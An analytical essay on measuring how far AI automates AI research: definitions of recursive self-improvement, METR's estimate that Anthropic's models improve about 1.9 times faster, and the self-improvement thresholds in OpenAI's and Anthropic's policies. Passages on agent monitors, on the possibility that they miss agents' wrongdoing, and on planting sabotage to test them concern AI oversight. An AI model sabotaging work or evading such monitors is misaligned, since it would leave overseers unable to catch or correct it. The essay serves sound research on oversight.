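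Comparing AI, human and mixed teams shows how much people still contribute, which a benchmark score for the AI alone doesn't. Suppose AI alone solves 60% of a set of research problems, people alone solve 50% and mixed teams solve 75%. People add 15 points even though the AI does better than they do alone. Those points suggest that human oversight is valuable if people mainly review the AI's output, but they aren't evidence about oversight if people and AI split the problems between them. Such experiments are expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the human participants differ.

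Some of the organisational measures are much cheaper to collect. One is compute's share of research spending, which is 60% for a lab that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on everything else. A rise to 80% could mean that AI is taking over human work, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the lab is training a bigger model. Chan and colleagues therefore also want to know how labs divide their compute, since automation should shift more of it towards running AI models internally. A fall in the number of researchers would also suggest automation, but a lab might well hire more researchers if they became more productive.

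Several of the measures concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by doing routine work so that people have more time to check. It would be a serious warning if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased, though either change alone would be less worrying.

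Anthropic's figures on oversight show why the measures have to work together. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that its real-time monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their actions, IT之家 reports. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Planting sabotage and counting how much the monitor catches, as Chan and colleagues propose, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

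Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, whether people or AI do the work. OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A steeper fall in this loss would show faster progress without anyone having to decide who "led" a task. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. It also doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI rather than from extra chips or staff.

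### Code share and research speed

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code, but the company did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Both can be true because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much research, even though AI writes all the code. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

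The value of the code matters too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic largely agrees and calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It still thinks the rise indicates a real acceleration, because the company doesn't reward anyone for writing more lines.

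How much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress is also uncertain. In a survey of 130 people, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough. Cotra later put the figure at about tenfold. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic's pace doesn't settle which figure is right, because nobody has a reliable measure of how productive the staff were.

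Another problem with measuring AI's share of the work is that AI changes what work a company does, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives them as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have been done. Such fixes raise AI's share of the work and may be very useful, but they don't save four years of research time, because nobody would have spent that time on them.

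Critics can also object that people still choose the problems, and that this matters most. Anthropic replies that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, each person could direct far more work. For example, if choosing problems were 5% of the work and Claude did the rest, a researcher who only chose problems could direct up to 20 times as much work.

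This is a good argument that AI can speed up research a great deal without good judgment. It is weaker support for Anthropic's further conclusion that the acceleration would compound, because a company can free people from the other 95% of the work only once. After that, progress would keep speeding up only if the feedback loop was strong enough. Anthropic also thinks Claude's judgment may improve as its other abilities have, but the 129 detours are early and rather narrow evidence for this.

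### Chips, data and the choice of categories

Neither company's stages have a separate category for chips or data. If a lab doubled its supply of chips and changed nothing else, its next model would probably be better, but AI's share of the research would stay the same. Epoch AI's taxonomy puts datasets in the same phase as code, so an agent that wrote a million practice problems and one that rewrote the training software could both count under "build". To find out which input improved, an analyst has to classify the work again.

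The omission can distort measures of research activity. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Greater use of coding agents may have helped, but OpenAI points out that its compute supply had also grown a lot. Compute can also move quickly between projects. After OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on its Astra model that month, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab could therefore slow work on one model while its overall research continued at nearly the same level.

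Both companies recognise the problem. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic now reports how it allocates its chips. It also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a small share of the chips doesn't necessarily mean a small safety effort.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the company's measures into inputs (such as agent use), process (such as research activity) and outputs. This is an improvement because it separates effort from results. But the outputs include lines of code and numbers of experiments alongside a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index measures whether the models got better, so an analyst who wants to know whether the activity led to progress should give it much more weight than the other two.

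The companies also decide what to measure and when to declare success. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the intern goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which its measures would trigger limits.

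Both companies have partly answered this criticism by borrowing categories from Epoch AI instead of inventing their own. OpenAI also argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor measures such as the 26%.

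Borrowed categories help with comparisons, but each company still chooses the sample and does the rating. Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's work for its session success rates, its test of next steps and its 26% estimate. The outside evaluators could help most by rating a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks again without seeing Claude's ratings. If they often disagreed with Claude about which tasks it had led, the 26% would need a wide margin of error.

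## Decide whether a case is recursive or ordinary AI-assisted progress

Even a perfect measure of how much research AI does wouldn't show whether the resulting progress is recursive. One lab could hand 90% of its work to AI, speed up once and stay at the new speed. Another could hand over 30% and find that each new model makes the next one cheaper to build. Which of them counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and people define the term very differently.

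### Four definitions in use

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes 28 works, from Good's 1965 paper to a June 2026 newsletter. Most of the terms it surveys appear in only one work. Some definitions describe a result. For instance, the economist William Nordhaus defined the "singularity" as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year, and Davidson defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. These definitions don't help much in classifying a case at one lab, because AI could speed up its own development for years before world output changed much.

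Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ mainly in how much feedback they require. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone agrees RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. They list the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for full autonomy.

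The Google DeepMind paper *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes another condition: each gain must make the next one easier. This is stricter than requiring only some feedback, but it doesn't require progress to accelerate.

| Test | A case passes if | Who uses it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI contributes to the development of AI | Karpathy, Patel, Musk | A record of AI doing some of the work |
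| Recursive gain | The improved system is better at making the next improvement | Sunehag | Old and new systems compared on the same job |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress would keep speeding up with staff and chips fixed | Lambert, roughly | Estimates of the loop's strength |
| Full autonomy | AI designs and builds its successor without people | Favaro and Clark | A whole development cycle without human decisions |

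The LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* divides the term differently. In "easy" RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI systems. In "hard" RSI, a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. This distinction concerns what the work improves, which is a separate decision from whether a case is recursive. Both kinds could be fast or slow, and both could involve people.

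### Any feedback from AI to AI development

The weakest test is easy to apply because it requires no forecast or agreed threshold. It also detects the process at its beginning, when there is the most time to respond.

Unfortunately, almost any technology would pass an equivalent test. Machinists used lathes to make parts for better lathes long before computers existed, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. Within AI, the test would count work by people who have never thought about AI research. According to Sunehag, the code-hosting site GitHub reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and developers train frontier models on selected code from such sites. A hobbyist who publishes a website that Claude helped fix may therefore have contributed AI-written training data to a later model.

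AI differs from a lathe because it does some of the thinking, but requiring that adds a condition about the kind of help, so the test no longer covers *any* feedback. The plain version is best for ruling cases out. If investors pay for more chips and a team trains a bigger model without using AI in its work, the progress isn't recursive in any sense. Few leading labs still work like that, so the test now separates very few of the disputed cases.

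### A gain that makes the next gain easier

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis were true, every more intelligent AI would be a better designer of AI. The second test is to check whether this holds in each case.

Sunehag compares systems by their "grasp", meaning how well they perform at each amount of work when given the same information. A chess expert may see almost at once what a novice has to calculate at length. A system with a poor grasp of a task can still succeed by "grind", which takes a lot of work. When the task is improving an AI system, Sunehag calls the recursive gain positive if the new system that an AI helps to build is better at the next round of improvement. The new system might need less work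 to make a similar improvement, or make a bigger one with the same resources and information. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

A fair trial gives the old and new systems the same improvement task with equal resources:

1. Decide what belongs to each system. If the scaffold is inside the boundary, the prompts it writes are the system's own work. If it is outside, they are help.
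2. Give both systems the same starting point and goal, such as one training program and a target for prediction error.
3. Give them the same information. The newer model shouldn't have met the solution in its training data.
4. Give them the same budget for running the models, for experiments and for human help.
5. Repeat the trial with small and large budgets, because one system may do better with little computing and the other with a lot.
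6. Run it again when the next generation arrives.

METR's experiment on speeding up NanoGPT training already has several of these features. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the training target stays the same and only the method can change. METR also combines the AI's running costs, the computing for experiments and human working time into a single monetary cost. METR used this approach to compare agents with people, but it could also compare two generations of one company's models and give a direct estimate of recursive gain.

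Passing this test doesn't mean progress will speed up. Suppose an old agent needs 1,000 chip-hours to make a training program 10% faster, and its successor needs 600 for the same job. The recursive gain on this task is positive. The successor then starts work on the improved program, where the easy changes are gone, and the next 10% takes 1,200 chip-hours. That is less than the 2,000 the old agent would have needed, but more than the 1,000 it needed for the first 10%.

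Conversely, Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate over calendar time even while comparable improvements take more and more work, if enough additional people, machines and shared knowledge go into the research. A lab that doubles its number of agents every few months might look recursive for this reason alone.

The second test is useful because it separates a better product from a better producer. It compares two existing systems, so it can be run as an experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed original agent was a small trial of this kind, and the version with improving agents did better. But the test sets no minimum gain, so an agent that saves 1% of the work would pass. The result also applies only to the task in the trial. A model could become much better at speeding up code without getting better at deciding what to research. Anyone who uses this test should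 therefore report the size of the gain, the task and the number of generations.

### Self-sustaining acceleration

To find out whether a loop outruns the growing difficulty of research, an analyst has to measure both. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines them in a "reproduction number", much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection leads to more than one other:

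*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Only part of this benefit survives testing and integration into the next system, and Burtsev calls that share, χ, operational closure. The last term, σ, is the rate at which research gets harder as AI advances. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

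For example, if *a* is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1, then *R* is 1.2. If a backlog in code review lowers χ to 0.4, *R* falls to 0.8, although the model is as capable as before.

The condition closely resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues derived for their diagrams. In their terms, research gets harder at a rate of 1 minus the self-feedback. The earlier example, with a core loop of 0.6 and self-feedback of 0.5, has an *R* of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.2.

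The formula doesn't include the basic speed of research. A lab that hires more people and buys more chips may progress much faster with the same *R*. Fast progress therefore isn't enough to show that a loop has passed the threshold, and a loop can pass it before anyone notices an acceleration.

The length of a development cycle affects how quickly the acceleration becomes visible. In Burtsev's model, the extra progress from an improvement can't grow faster than ln *R* ÷ τ, however fast the research is, where τ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With an *R* of 1.2, the extra progress takes at least 1.9 years to double if the cycle is six months, and at least 11 months if it is three.

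*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also treats cycle time as important and neglected. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential and keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. A case that passes the third test could therefore lead to a wide range of futures, some of them fairly undramatic.

A loop can also pass the test and later fail it. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability *x* approaches a limit, which the model sets at 1. Using Burtsev's illustrative formula, σ = 2 ÷ (1 − *x*), and supposing that χ × *a* stays at 5, the results are:

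| Capability *x* | Rate at which research gets harder, σ | Reproduction number *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |

A scientific advance could move the limit and start the loop again, so a classification under this test needs a date.

The test also needs a boundary. Suppose two labs each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each lab alone would fail the test, but the pair has a combined *R* of 1.1 and passes. An analyst who studied one lab at a time would miss the acceleration.

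This test comes closest to what worries people about an intelligence explosion. It allows human participation because Burtsev counts human researchers as part of the system. A lab whose staff quickly check and adopt good AI work can have a higher χ than a fully automated lab whose results keep failing their tests.

The threshold cannot be observed directly, and it makes a small difference look large. A loop at 0.95 and one at 1.05 would be hard to tell apart for several cycles, and a loop a little below 1 could still speed up AI progress considerably for a time. Calling that loop "not recursive" would be correct under this definition but could badly mislead a government preparing for the effects.

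### Full autonomy

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the best-known users of this strict definition, also applied it in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), which put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A month later, according to Cunningham's survey, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which AI designs its own successor, from a more "prosaic" kind, in which AI labs' productivity speeds up and the gains compound, which suggests that Clark needs a looser definition as well.

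With full autonomy, the number of human researchers would no longer limit progress, and a company could develop a new model without anyone understanding how. A test that requires full autonomy is also hard to pass by counting lines of code.

But it excludes some very fast loops. Suppose AI plans, trains and tests a new model every two weeks, and a manager spends ten minutes reading a summary before approving the next run. This case fails, but would pass if the company removed the manager, even though each cycle would be only ten minutes shorter. The approval makes almost no difference to the speed of progress, but it may matter a great deal for control if the manager understands the summary and would sometimes refuse. An analyst should record speed and control separately. For control, the grades of loop closure that Chen and colleagues use are better than a simple yes or no.

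A slow loop can also pass the test. Cunningham's survey includes three milestones from Cotra. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector going after all the humans leave. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. An AI at adequacy could design a slightly better successor by itself, but at enormous cost and more slowly than the people it replaced. It would be fully autonomous without accelerating progress. Because a case can fail an earlier test and still pass a later one, an analyst should apply all four.

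### METR's evidence on Anthropic

Anthropic in 2026 is a good test case because METR could examine it from inside. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

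METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

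That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 may not apply well to Anthropic.

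A single large jump can look like a change of pace. A jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate before and after it, could explain the public models' scores on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining points fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. There are too few models to decide between these accounts, but both include a lasting acceleration. The difference matters because a jump from one much larger model would provide little evidence about feedback.

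An acceleration also doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the 1.9 is mostly a further increase. Still, the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research.

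### How METR separated AI from compute and staff

METR could examine training compute fairly directly because it had Anthropic's records. Steady growth in compute helps explain steady progress, but compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain a doubled pace. METR is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. Chips for experiments are a separate input, and a lab could speed up research by giving its staff more of them even if training runs grew at the old rate.

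The effect of staffing was harder to separate from the effect of AI. METR had headcount data and asked researchers what had changed. One said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

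METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It based this judgement on several kinds of evidence and published no calculation. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues also inferred. If the pace actually rose only 1.4-fold, the same 80% means that AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both effects would be important, but they imply very different strengths for the loop.

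Readers can't check the 80% because the reasons for the attribution were redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would hurt the company commercially and help rival labs speed up. That is a reasonable motive for a company that says it worries about a race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important step in the argument.

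### Which tests Anthropic passes

If the test is whether any feedback exists, Anthropic easily passes, because Claude writes most of the company's code. It would pass even on the lowest of METR's estimates.

AI probably produces recursive gains on well-specified tasks. The closest thing to a fair trial is Anthropic's own speed test, in which later Claude models sped up the same training code much more than earlier ones did. A proper comparison would give each model the same budget, and it would help to know how much computing each one used.

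The answer also depends on whether the analyst counts computation as well as human effort. Sunehag points out that human effort per improvement can fall while machine computation per improvement rises. The researcher who can now try far more ideas spends less time on each, but the company may be using many more chips to find each improvement. The evidence for recursive gain is strong if only human time counts, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question if chips count equally.

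Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest of the four to judge. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration gave a 9% gain in research effort per index point, below the 15% needed, but METR's findings suggest the true gain may have been growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the loop link by link:

- **From capability to research labour.** A moderate rise in the index led to a large rise in useful labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
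- **From labour to total research effort.** A doubled pace rules out the view that scarce compute cancels the benefit of extra labour almost immediately. Compute could still become the limit a little later, and some better algorithms may appear only as training runs grow.
- **From effort back to capability.** Some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that research effort produces more than Davidson had assumed.

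Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's part in the speedup should instead raise their estimate of the last link, since something must explain the faster progress. This doesn't follow if the explanation is hiring, because new staff are an outside input and are not evidence about either link. Overall, Davidson updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, and much more towards AI fully automating AI research soon.

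*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence for a strong loop, though a year covers only a few model generations.

The pace over the coming generations will also be informative. Because discoveries get harder, Cotra expects that even a steady doubled pace would require more and more help from AI. But an analyst would need estimates of both the gain and the growing difficulty over several cycles to establish that *R* is above 1, and Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic may have passed this test, but outsiders can't tell.

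Anthropic does not pass the test of full autonomy. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". By that test, all of the acceleration is ordinary AI-assisted progress, and it would still be ordinary if Claude did everything except choose which model to train next.

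## Write the boundary into company thresholds and laws

A company that has promised to act when AI starts to drive its research has to choose a test, write it down and decide who checks the result. So does a legislature that wants to ban the process, although an analyst can report all four verdicts on Anthropic without choosing among them.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntary policies that link safety measures to what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

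A model is at the "Critical" level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

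Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains two tests for automated AI research, and passing either is enough. The first is whether the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic counts this test as passed if it sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to speed up further if it continues.

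| Test | What it measures | Channels it covers | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Usefulness to researchers | AI help with AI research | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical, first sign | Capability | AI that does the research itself | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, second sign | Speed | Any work by the model that shortens development | The same halt |
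| Anthropic, substitution | Capability and cost | Research and engineering at Anthropic | Public risk reports with outside review, stronger security, and logs of all critical development work |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Speed and its cause | Automated research and engineering | The same measures |

Anthropic explicitly excludes gains from extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity. If Claude earns more money and Anthropic spends it on chips, the resulting faster progress doesn't count. It's less clear whether progress would count if Claude designed a better chip, because the design work is automated engineering but the gain comes from more computing power.

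OpenAI's speed test is much harder to pass than Anthropic's. Suppose AI cut the step from o1 to o3 from 20 weeks to 10. Doubling the pace would meet Anthropic's test if the other conditions held, but OpenAI's test would require cutting the step to four weeks. OpenAI also promises a much stronger response. An early threshold with mild consequences and a late one with severe consequences can both make sense, but a headline that a lab has "crossed its self-improvement threshold" means little unless it specifies the threshold.

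OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 about complying with new laws in California and the EU, and wrote there that the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The word "superhuman" is the weak point in that wording. An agent could beat every human at speeding up training code and still be unable to choose a research question, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would then have to halt development. The blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that if OpenAI means something beyond this narrow kind of superhuman performance, it should give the public a criterion. It also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement.

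The speed test has the opposite problem, because a company whose AI tripled the pace of progress for years would never reach it. A company that did reach it would find out late, since at four weeks per generation, three new generations could arrive during three months of waiting for confirmation. OpenAI accounts for this delay by labeling the test a "lagging indicator" and pairing it with a leading one. It also intends the High level to prompt investment in safety and security well before a model becomes Critical.

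### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than OpenAI has. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. A month later, the company had to say publicly whether it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic does this in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR replied that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

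By August the argument was about acceleration. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description for the public.

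METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Both sides therefore agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a company should tell the public when its estimate is just below the threshold. Anthropic's sentence matched its best guess, but most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was still some distance away, and a gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's separate assessment of the company produced results from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions. METR has the stronger argument, because this close to a threshold, readers learn more from the range than from which side the midpoint falls on.

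Other documents from the same months gave different impressions. According to Mowshowitz, the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies a new model) put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

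Within days, Anthropic gave two more answers. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In an amended prospectus on 10 November, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

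Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. An expectation gives earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders can hardly check it, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Twice as fast as what?

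Under Anthropic's policy, the pace of progress has to be double each of two baselines. One is the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has observed, over at least three model generations, without that help. Suppose a lab's models now gain 20 points a year on a capability index:

| Baseline | Points a year | Current pace compared with it |
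|---|---|---|
| Average before AI helped much | 10 | 2.0 times |
| Fastest three generations before AI helped much | 12 | 1.7 times |
| Expected today without AI | 8 | 2.5 times |

This lab hasn't crossed Anthropic's line, because 20 is less than twice 12. It would have crossed a line that used either of the other baselines alone. Anthropic's 2025 version compared growth in effective training compute with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024.

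The July revision settled a case where the baselines conflict. Suppose the lab's pace has stayed at 12 points a year, but would have fallen to 6 without AI because discoveries are getting harder. AI is doubling the pace compared with having no AI, but the pace isn't rising over time. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the growing difficulty could keep offsetting AI's help.

The threshold therefore misses a lab that depends on AI for half of its progress. Anthropic defends this by saying that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, not steady progress. That is reasonable for a rule about speed, but a regulator more worried about human control would still want to know about such a lab, because its staff might no longer be able to do or check the research without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

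METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast also depends on its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. But Anthropic's engineers had a coding agent from February 2025, so part of the baseline includes some help from AI, which makes the increase look smaller.

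An earlier baseline would change the result much more. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general sped up by about 90% around April 2024. METR's 1.9 would become roughly 3.6 (1.9 × 1.9) if measured against the pace before then. The two figures cover different sets of models, so 3.6 isn't a real estimate, but it shows how much a company could change its result by choosing its own starting date.

A company could also choose what to measure. Anthropic explains its doubling with an example:

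1. In a normal year, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold.
2. A doubled pace fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

If training compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. The same lab could therefore report that overall progress had doubled, that algorithmic progress had tripled or, by Cotra's estimate, that its researchers were working about ten times as fast. If algorithmic progress only doubled, effective compute would grow 27-fold, 1.5 times the normal pace and well below the line. A law that applied when AI made research "twice as fast" would have to say which of these quantities it meant, or the company could choose.

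The acceleration test could also give a false alarm. Suppose a lab's staff invent a training method that doubles the pace of progress for a year, and Claude writes the code for it. Automation would plausibly have played a substantial part, and for months nobody could tell whether the trend would continue. It is reasonable for an early warning to go off too often rather than too seldom, but less so the more severe the consequences of triggering it.

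### What follows from crossing the line

Crossing the threshold has fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. The company calls a model that crosses it "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer has to see a nearly complete version. The reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, publishes comments on the report, with a target of 30 days.

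Anthropic also sets out what any developer at this level should be able to show. For example, the developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard whatever its competitors do. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over them, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It reasons that if only careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

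Under that reasoning, crossing the line may change very little during a close race, when a company is most likely to cross it. Reaching OpenAI's Critical level would change much more. But OpenAI hasn't yet specified the safeguards that would end the resulting halt, so it would have to write the most important part of the rule under pressure.

Companies can also rewrite thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold but doesn't seem harmful, the lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects labs to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't.

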